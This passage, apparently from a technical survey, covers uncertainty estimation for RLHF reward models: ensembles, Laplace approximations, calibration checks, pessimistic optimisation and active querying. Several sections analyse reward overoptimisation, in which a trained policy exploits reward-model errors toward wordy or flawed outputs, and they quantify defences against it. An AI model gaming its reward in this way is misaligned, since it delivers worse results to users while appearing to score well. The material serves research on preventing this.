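More comparisons of the same kind do not make the weight on false statements any more certain. After 100 comparisons, the model scores a summary 0.95 higher if it contains one more point and one more false statement, although its true score is 1 lower. The range of two standard deviations around this estimate, from −1.10 to 3.00, includes the true difference of −1. Ten comparisons between summaries that differ by one false statement would reduce the standard deviation of that weight from 1 to about 0.6.

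In an untested direction, the range depends entirely on the prior. If the developer had set s to 0.1, the estimated weight on false statements would be 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true value would lie 20 standard deviations away.

The range for a single reward can be much wider than the range for the gap between two rewards. For a single output, the feature list φ takes the place of z. In the example after 100 comparisons, the reward for a summary with three points and two false statements has a standard deviation of 2.10, and the reward for one with two points and two false statements has a standard deviation of 2.05. The gap between these rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.22, because the unknown penalty for false statements applies to both and cancels.

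### Methods for neural networks

For a whole neural network, H would need a row and a column for each of billions of weights. A common solution is to apply the Laplace approximation only to the final scoring layer and freeze the rest of the network. If that layer takes 4,096 features as input, H has about 17 million entries.

*RewardUQ* simplifies this further in its experiments by leaving out the factors p_i(1 − p_i), so that new comparisons can be added to H without recomputing the whole sum. Each comparison then has a weight of 1 instead of at most 0.25, which at least halves the reported uncertainty in well-tested directions.

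Most other methods make several predictions for the same output and treat their spread as the uncertainty.

| Method | What differs between predictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | The whole network | Training, memory and scoring all grow with the number of models |
| Small heads | The scoring network on top of shared features | Low, since the large network runs once per output |
| LoRA ensemble | Thin matrices added throughout the network | Little memory, but the large network runs once per member |
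| Monte Carlo dropout | Which features are switched off | One trained model with repeated predictions |
| Epistemic neural network | An extra input | A few per cent more parameters in a large model |
| Preference EKF | The position in a small space of possible weights | Low for small networks, untested on large language models |

**Full ensembles** consist of complete reward models trained from different random starting points, sometimes on resampled versions of the data. They allow the most variation between members, but five models need five times as much compute as one. The members usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels, so they can share any mistake that comes from either.

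**Small heads** take much less compute. RewardUQ's version has 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, which add about 11 million parameters to a network with 4,096 features. When small heads fail, it is usually because they have become too similar during training. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) therefore penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. In the summaries example, each head would keep a different weight on false statements, so the heads would disagree about them. A penalty that pulled every head towards zero would instead make them agree, by giving false statements no weight.

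**LoRA ensembles** let each member adjust the features as well as the final score. RewardUQ uses eight members with rank-16 matrices. It tests this method only on networks of up to 4 billion parameters because the method requires so much computation. The members all start from the same pretrained network, so they vary less than separately pretrained networks would.

**Monte Carlo dropout** switches off random features each time the model makes a prediction. The spread it produces may have little to do with the amount of data. For a linear reward with dropout rate q, the variance of the gap is

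[q/(1 − q)] · Σ θ_j² z_j²,

if the same features are off for both outputs and the others are scaled up to compensate. In the example, a dropout rate of 10% gives a standard deviation of about a third for one main point, after 100 comparisons or 10,000. For false statements it gives zero, because their fitted weight is zero. The method is therefore most confident about the one feature that nobody has tested. Deep networks behave in more complicated ways, but researchers have long disputed how well dropout measures their uncertainty.

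**Epistemic neural networks** take an extra input, the epistemic index, that is unrelated to the text. When changing the index changes the output, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) interprets that variation as uncertainty that future data might resolve. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which the index specifies which member to use.

Many of these networks include a fixed random prior function. Each prediction is then the sum of a trained part and a random part that never changes. Near the training data, the trained part learns to cancel the random part so that the sum fits the labels. Far from the data nothing cancels it, so the predictions differ. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), the random part is

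α · Σ k_i p_i(x), summed over i = 1, …, 8,

where the p_i are tiny fixed networks, the index is a list of eight random numbers k_i, and α sets the strength of the prior.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built such a reward model on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma. A main head gives the best estimate of the reward, and an index from 1 to 100 selects one fixed network and one trained network whose outputs are added to that estimate. Training the main head also updates Gemma, but training the 100 additional networks does not. The additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

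The weak point is the choice of prior. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found on a simulated control task that the prior determines the network's uncertainty estimates. If the random prior function changes slowly with its input, the predictions agree even far from the data, and if it changes quickly, they disagree even close to the data. Separate prior networks can also add many parameters, as *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) notes.

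**Preference EKF** (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*) avoids training several models. It builds on the observation that a network can often learn to solve a task even if its weights change in only a few directions. The method has four steps.

1. Train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and record the weights after each step.
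2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most, and describe any further change by 200 coordinates.
3. After each new comparison, update a bell curve over these coordinates with an extended Kalman filter.
4. Draw random coordinates from the bell curve and convert each draw into a full set of weights, which gives as many reward models as needed.

Engineers use Kalman filters to estimate quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. Here the filter estimates the reward model's weights, and each human choice is a measurement. The extended Kalman filter approximates the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate. A full covariance matrix for 5,000 weights would have 25 million entries, while one for 200 coordinates has 40,000.

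Zhou and Biyik compared the method with four others on 12 simulated control tasks, using 60 simulated comparisons per task. It predicted unseen choices at least as well as the others. It also trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, partly because it processes each comparison only once. The reward networks had only two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest reward models. The method also ignores any uncertainty outside the 200 directions. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted choices well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in what people wanted.

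### Why heads can agree and be wrong

Heads on a shared network receive only the features that the network computes. If these features are the same for a correct answer and one with a subtle error, their difference z is zero, and every head gives both answers the same reward. The formula √(zᵀH⁻¹z) also gives zero, so the model appears certain that the answers are equally good. Adding heads or random priors on top of the same features cannot help, because they would also receive identical inputs for both answers.

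This fits RewardUQ's finding that methods with a frozen network gained most from starting with a model already trained on preferences. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. This evidence is indirect, because RewardUQ did not measure how often all the heads made the same mistake. The members of LoRA and full ensembles can learn different features, which reduces the problem but does not protect against errors in the labels they all train on.

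### Models that predict a mean and a variance

Some reward models return a mean and a variance for each output in a single prediction. For example, *TryOnReward* (2026) does this for images that show how clothes would look on a person. To predict which of two images a person will choose, it averages σ(r₁ − r₂) over the Gaussian distributions of their rewards, r₁ and r₂.

This variance is mainly aleatoric. It pulls the predicted win rate towards 50%, because random error in the rewards makes choices less consistent. A mean gap of 2 with a variance of 4 for each output gives a win rate of about 73%, about the same as a gap of 1 with no variance. If people really are that inconsistent, even unlimited data won't reduce the variance. For an unfamiliar output, the network's variance estimate is extrapolated and may be small.

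The same distinction applies to the model by Hong and colleagues that learns a preference from examples in its prompt. It gives each output a score and a confidence, and combines these for a pair of outputs into a distribution over the win probability. The distribution's standard deviation is √[μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)], where μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability and τ grows with the two confidence values. The training loss is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the standard deviation at this optimum is 0.24 for one example and 0.05 for 16. The model's confidence therefore depends partly on λ, which the developer chose, and may not reflect how much information the model has about the pair.

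### Checking a range for something nobody observes

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Among pairs where it gives the first output a 70% chance, people should choose that output 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups of similar probability and computes

Σ (n_m/n) · |observed win rate − average predicted probability|,

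where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and n the total. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if each pair appears in both orders, but it is useless.

Checking a range of rewards is harder because nobody ever observes the reward. RewardUQ's solution is to turn the ranges into limits on the win rate, which people's choices can contradict. The highest plausible win rate for the first output is

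σ(r₁_high − r₂_low),

and the lowest is σ(r₁_low − r₂_high). The researchers group pairs with similar upper limits and compare the average limit with the observed win rate. If the average limit is 70% and the first output wins 74% of the time, the group has an error of 4 percentage points. If it wins 60% of the time, the error is zero.

Very wide ranges pass this test easily, since every win rate falls between 0 and 100%. The test can also miss errors that cancel within a group. If half the pairs have a true win rate of 90% and half have 40%, the average of 65% is below an upper limit of 70%, although that limit is wrong for the first half. And because the test uses human choices, it cannot detect a flaw that people overlook.

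Another check is whether predictions with low uncertainty are more accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) measured errors on the half of the predictions that each method was most confident about. For dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals (ranges whose width is based on errors on held-out data), these errors were generally lower than for a random selection of predictions, but results varied by dataset and measure. The paper's own method, which combines a model's uncertainty with calibrated intervals, did best.

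### How the methods compare in RewardUQ

Most earlier work used a single method of estimating uncertainty and judged it by how well the system trained with it performed. RewardUQ compares four methods directly: small heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout in a model trained with DPO, and the Laplace approximation for a linear scoring layer.

The researchers started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models described earlier. They trained on three datasets (UltraFeedback with 62,000 pairs, Skywork with 77,000 and Tulu 3 with 273,000) and tested on RewardBench. They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI.

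A prediction counts as confident if the reward ranges of the two outputs do not overlap. The main score rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones:

C_right / (right + 0.2 · wrong) − C_wrong / (wrong + 0.2 · right),

where C_right and C_wrong are the numbers of confident right and wrong predictions. Suppose that a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and is confident about 400 of these and about 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37.

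The linear layer with the Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the share of confident correct answers. Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

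Calibration differed less. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the error of the limits below 0.04, but the error of the limits rose sharply for the small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model. Small models gave many predictions close to 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest.

The ranking depends on debatable choices. A model with no uncertainty would be confident about every pair, and with the same 800 right answers it would score 0.40, more than the cautious model above. The rule about overlapping ranges also ignores errors that two outputs share, so it can mark a pair as uncertain even when the gap between them is well known. The ranges extended two standard deviations either side for the small heads and dropout but only half a standard deviation for the linear layer, so the linear layer counts as confident more easily.

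RewardUQ did not train policies with these reward models or use them to select comparisons, so a method that scores well might not help with either.

### Confidence intervals when annotators differ

Formal confidence intervals are possible under stronger assumptions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that everyone shares one linear reward but that some people follow it more reliably than others. A person chooses the first output with probability σ(aΔ), where the multiplier a depends on traits such as age, education and familiarity with AI. The method alternately improves the reward weights θ and the coefficients γ that link traits to a.

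Learning the multipliers uses up some of the information in the labels. The information left for the reward weights is

J = J_θθ − J_θγ J_γγ⁻¹ J_γθ,

where J_θθ and J_γγ are the Fisher information per comparison about θ and γ, and the other two terms measure how far the data confuse them. With n comparisons, the standard error of one output's reward is √(φᵀJ⁻¹φ/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side.

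In a simulation with three features, the 95% intervals contained the true reward 92 to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600. Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to PRISM, with 2,048 features and about 34,000 training comparisons. That is about 17 comparisons per feature, compared with 200 in the 600-comparison simulation, so the large-sample theory is less certain to hold.

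They used the result to compare answers from two chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly. For a film review, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the gap ran from −1.138 to 1.183, which includes zero, so they counted a tie. For a Bloody Mary recipe, the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708 in favour of Zephyr, even though Zephyr had replaced the vodka with tequila. Over 805 prompts, Zephyr had only six more wins than losses.

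Liu and colleagues calculate these intervals for gaps by adding the variances of the two rewards. They treat the rewards' errors as independent because the answers come from different chatbots, but both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. In the earlier example of two summaries with two false statements each, this method would give a standard deviation of 2.94 for the gap instead of 0.22. For other pairs, it could give an interval that is too narrow. Applying the formula to the difference between the two feature lists would avoid the problem.

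The theory also assumes that comparisons are independent. In PRISM, however, 1,500 people supplied 42,306 pairs, or about 28 each, and many pairs share an answer. This dependence can make the intervals too narrow, including those for the effects of annotators' traits. For instance, the estimated effect of fluent English on reliability is 0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014 that is probably too narrow.

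## Optimising a policy against an uncertain reward

Accuracy on held-out comparisons shows how well a reward model does on typical outputs. But training moves a policy towards the outputs with the highest scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A small average error in the reward can therefore cause a large loss for the trained policy.

### How selection magnifies errors

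Suppose that the true rewards of a language model's outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. In best-of-16 sampling, the selected output has an average score of 2.50, but its average true reward is only 1.25. The other half of the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If X is the true reward and Z the error, both with bell curves centred on zero, the true reward makes up a share

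Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

of the score, on average. Errors of this kind make the result disappointing, but the true reward still rises with n.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the reward model is exactly right about 999 outputs in 1,000. The remaining output has a flaw that the model misses, so the model gives it a score of 6 although its true reward is −5.

| Outputs sampled (n) | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average score of the selected output | Its average true reward |
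|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | −5.0 |

Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed output, so the flaw lowers accuracy on held-out comparisons by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet best-of-1,000 sampling gives worse results than taking a single output at random. Liu and colleagues also point out in their statistical survey that the error that matters is the one at the output the optimiser picks. In practice, the outputs it picks are often repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

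### Coverage and the failure of the best estimate

These errors are most likely where the data have poor coverage, that is, where the compared outputs do not represent those the trained policy will produce. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four outputs in which poor coverage makes maximum likelihood fail however many comparisons there are. The reward is linear, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9 on three features. People compare outputs 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and outputs 2 and 3 in the other.

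| Output | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if output 2 beats output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Outputs 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine its weight precisely. The weight on the first feature depends on a single label. Output 2 is worse than output 3 by 1, so it wins their one comparison 27% of the time. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight as large as the fitting procedure allows. (The last column assumes a large n and a limit of 2 on the length of the weight list.)

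A greedy policy, which always produces the output with the highest fitted reward, now chooses output 1 and loses 1.0 compared with output 4. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27 in large samples. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.1 and state it for every n above 1. Their proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, but the result does not depend on this, because output 1 or 2 has the highest score whenever the first weight is positive, whatever the second weight is.

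### The pessimistic estimate

Pessimism means scoring an output by the low end of its plausible reward instead of the best estimate. Zhu and colleagues' version, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has three steps.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and form a confidence set, which contains every list of weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f. Here f is the error bound from Lemma 3.1, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
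2. For each possible policy, find the weights in this set that give it the lowest average reward.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest average reward is highest.

If φ_π is the average feature list of the policy's outputs, the worst case in step 2 is

θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖.

The formula ignores the limit on the length of θ. The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty, which is large when few comparisons varied in the direction of the policy's features. The vector v is a fixed reference, such as the most common feature list in the data. Subtracting v prevents the method from penalising uncertainty that all outputs share, which does not affect which output is best.

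In the four-output example with v = 0, the penalty on output 4 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because nearly every comparison tests its only feature, while the penalty on output 2 does not shrink because only one comparison tests the first feature. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case reward for output 2 is at most its true reward of −1. With enough comparisons, the method therefore chooses output 4, or at worst output 3, whose true reward is only 0.1 lower.

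The general guarantee follows from the same reasoning. If the true weights are in the set, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its worst case, which is at least the worst case of the best policy. The loss is therefore at most

2f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where φ* is the average feature list of the best policy's outputs. If this coverage term stays bounded, the loss falls in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than this rate, apart from constants. But f still contains the factor 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

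The data need to cover only the best policy's outputs. Bad outputs can be missing because the penalty keeps the policy away from them. The guarantee also holds in comparison with any other policy, so if the data do not cover the best policy, the method still performs nearly as well as the best policy they cover.

### When the lower bound reverses a choice

Suppose output A has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and output B has an estimated reward of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A has the higher estimate, but a cautious policy that subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate chooses B, because A then scores 0.5 and B scores 1.2.

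Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the estimates already include a suitable prior. If they are raw measurements, and true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rule for selected outputs shrinks A's estimate to 0.62 and B's to 1.38. B is then better on average, and the lower bound corrects the mistake of choosing A. If the estimates already include a suitable prior, A is better by 0.5 on average and has a 63% chance of being the better output, so choosing B gives up some average reward in exchange for less risk.

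### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring the decline in true reward would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses and always preferred the response it scored higher, so the labels had no noise. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one and tracked the policy's gold reward.

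They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula for this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. These formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β), and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β doubles the peak's height and its distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000.

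"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mainly to outputs unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better within the range that people compared, the reward model would favour length far beyond it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

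More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much data helped substantially. The experiments yielded no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons.

### What later work changes

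*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with OPT, a family of openly available language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results about as well as a quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

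*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies the missing formula for the number of comparisons M. In its theory, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a fraction p of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt, and K is the KL divergence allowed. No method can then raise the average true reward by more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others, so a policy can at best choose the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

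In the experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the fitted reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit starts at 600 comparisons and shows little sign of the earlier threshold at 2,000. With noisy labels, √log M explained about 95%.

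The formula also suggests that K should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify optimising further by about 2.3 units of KL divergence. But the experiments located each peak using the gold reward, which developers do not have. They also used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled outputs instead of training policies.

### The KL penalty

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty in the objective R. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy weights each output's starting probability by exp(r/β). In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 is flawed but scores 6, this weighting gives the following results.

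| Penalty strength β | Flawed share of the policy's outputs | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 96% | −4.70 |

The best setting, near β = 1.65, gives a true reward of about 0.43. Without the flawed outputs, β = 0.5 would give a reward of 2. A penalty strong enough to control the flawed outputs also holds back every good one, because it depends only on how far probabilities move, not on how reliable each score is.

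Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold reward than those trained without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Ensembles

With an ensemble, the two usual cautious scores are the minimum of the members' rewards and

mean − λ · variance,

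where λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five reward models give output A rewards of 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 0.7, and output B rewards of 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8.

| Score | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.09 | 1.99 |
| Mean minus 1 × variance | 1.68 | 1.98 |

When the reward is the minimum across several reward models, a low score from one model can rule out an output. With a variance penalty, the preferred output depends on the penalty's weight, λ. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

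Developers can also filter out outputs whose reward is uncertain. In best-of-n sampling, the user then never sees them. In reinforcement learning the effect is weaker, because leaving an output out of training does not make it less likely, as training on a low score would.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the two cautious scores and the plain mean in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but also ran versions with 25% of the labels wrong. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the reward models in the main experiments 44 million. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the random initialisation of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

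In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, all three ensemble scores raised the final gold reward above the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Since the plain mean also achieved gains of this size, much of the benefit probably came from averaging. But under heavy optimisation with noisy labels, the mean led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious scores did not.

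In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered performance. The cautious scores also helped with larger reward models and with more data, so their benefit adds to the gains from both.

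*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* tested the less resource-intensive design, in which several heads share a network. Using three heads reduced overoptimisation compared with using a single reward model.

### Errors that all members share

If five reward models each overrate long answers by 3 points, the minimum is also 3 points too high and the variance is zero.

Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of adding members. Suppose each model's error has variance V, and a fraction ρ of it is common to all k members. The error of their average then has variance

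V · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the error variance by 40%, and the reduction cannot exceed 50% however many members are used. Disagreement among members reflects only the part of the error that they do not share. With ρ = 0.9, estimating the typical error from disagreement gives about a third of the real value.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found evidence of both errors specific to one reward model and errors shared across models. Optimising a policy against one reward model did not improve the policy's score under another trained on the same data, so some errors were specific to each model. Ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained networks generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for reward training, and both did better than single reward models. But even the separately pretrained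 ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because all their members made similar errors. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute than the method of Coste and colleagues, who started every member from the same pretrained network.

### Variance-aware training

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward estimate alone and change the KL penalty, so that raising the probability of an output costs more if its reward is uncertain. Training maximises the average of

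r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where σ² is the variance of the estimated reward. More generally, the penalty can have a strength β as well. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( [r(x, y) − c(x)] / [βσ²(x, y)] − 1 ),

where c(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The paper's version leaves out c(x), which would make the policy depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale.)

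Suppose the starting policy produces the earlier outputs A (score 2.0, standard deviation 1.5) and B (score 1.5, standard deviation 0.3) half the time each. With β = 1, optimising with an ordinary KL penalty raises A's probability to 62%. The variance-aware penalty lowers it to 24%, because A's higher score is less reliable.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies in each of seven settings. In one setting, the policy was GPT-2. Ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each provided the reward estimates and variances, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. Average true rewards were statistically indistinguishable (0.31 for ordinary and 0.34 for variance-aware training). But variance-aware training reduced the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that did worse than the starting model from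 29% to 5%.

In the other six settings, the share of policies that did worse than the starting model also fell, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the weakest. These settings were more artificial because a language model gave each output a range of scores, training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The uncertainty estimates were therefore correct by construction, unlike real ones.

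Part of the improvement may also come from a stronger overall penalty. In the training objective, ordinary policies had a penalty weight of 1, while variance-aware policies had a weight equal to the variance, which is 33 for a range 20 points wide. A comparison with an ordinary penalty of the same average strength would show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute.

### The cost of caution

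Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest that caution mainly makes bad outcomes less likely, without raising the average. They acknowledge that ordinary training may earn more reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

Caution also rules out good outputs because they are unfamiliar. Suppose familiar answers have a known reward of 0.5. Half of the answers in an unfamiliar style have a reward of 3 and the other half −1, but the reward model cannot tell them apart, so it gives them all an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If the policy is trained to maximise the estimate minus one standard deviation, the unfamiliar style scores −1, which is below 0.5, so the policy never uses it. The policy therefore loses 0.5 in average reward and never produces the answers worth 3.

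Using the minimum reward across an ensemble makes the policy more cautious as members are added, even if the reward is no more uncertain. If the members' rewards for an output are normally distributed, the minimum of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of ten lies 1.54 below. Coste and colleagues note that this added caution can lower performance, although in their tests using the minimum matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of KL penalty.

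How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad output would do. A developer who samples 16 answers and can review the results faces less risk from overrated outputs than one who trains a policy for thousands of steps against a fixed reward model. In either case, an uncertainty penalty gives good and bad unfamiliar outputs the same score if their reward estimates and uncertainty ranges are the same, and the developer needs new comparisons to tell them apart.

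## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A cautious policy avoids outputs whose reward is uncertain. A developer who can still collect labels can use the same uncertainty to find where a new comparison would be useful. Active querying means choosing which comparisons people make based on how much information about the reward each is expected to provide.

### The querying loop

1. Fit the reward model to the labels collected so far and estimate its uncertainty.
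2. Generate candidate pairs, and score each by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Ask people about the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Add the new labels to the data, refit, and repeat until the money runs out.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, ran this loop with a gold reward model in place of people. Each round began with 500 prompts and ten responses per prompt, giving 22,500 possible pairs. They used the scoring rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random sample of 20,000 of these.

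Scoring a large pool of candidate questions takes a lot of computation, and the best question may not be in the pool. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs the most informative question. This suits tasks such as tuning a robot's controller, where almost any combination of settings is a valid option.

### Five scoring rules on one example

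Suppose a reward model for summaries has weights on headings, humour and false statements. Earlier labels have determined the penalty for a false statement almost exactly, at 2.94. The weights on headings and humour are both estimated at zero, but more labels give information about headings. For these two weights, the matrix H, which sums the information from the labels and the prior, is diag(10, 1), so their standard deviations are 0.32 and 1.

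There are three candidate pairs. In the headings pair, only the first summary has headings, so the difference in the two uncertain features is (1, 0). In the humour pair, the difference is (0, 1). In the mixed pair, the first summary has both headings and humour, and the second has neither and contains a false statement. The difference is (1, 1), and the model predicts that people will choose the first summary 95% of the time.

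| Measure | Headings pair | Humour pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted choice of the first summary | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Variance of the reward gap | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Variance of the choice probability | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Growth of log det H | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The simplest rule, closeness, selects the pair whose predicted choice probability is nearest to 50%. It cannot distinguish the headings pair from the humour pair, although a label on the humour pair is worth about eight times as much.

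A second rule selects the pair whose reward gap has the largest variance, zᵀH⁻¹z, where z is the difference in features. This favours the mixed pair, because its gap depends on both uncertain weights. But people will nearly always reject the summary with the false statement, so their choice reveals little about headings or humour. If the predicted chance of that choice stayed at 95%, this rule would select mixed pairs 22 times before selecting the humour pair. Those 22 labels would provide about as much information as five labels on the humour pair.

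Picking pairs by how much the ensemble disagrees about the choice probability avoids this mistake. Asghari and colleagues generate 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 pairs, and compute the probability of each choice under all 100 members of their ensemble. They then ask about the pair whose probabilities vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." But this rule undervalues lopsided pairs. Although the headings pair and the mixed pair have the same variance in the table, an answer about the mixed pair is nearly three times as informative, because a small shift in probability is easier to detect near 95% than near 50%.

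Expected information gain measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the reward. If h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p (1 bit at 50%, and 0 when the choice is certain), the gain is

h(average of p) − average of h(p),

with both averages over the plausible reward functions. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the reward were known. Zhou and Biyik use this rule, and their Kalman filter exists largely to supply the many plausible reward models it needs.

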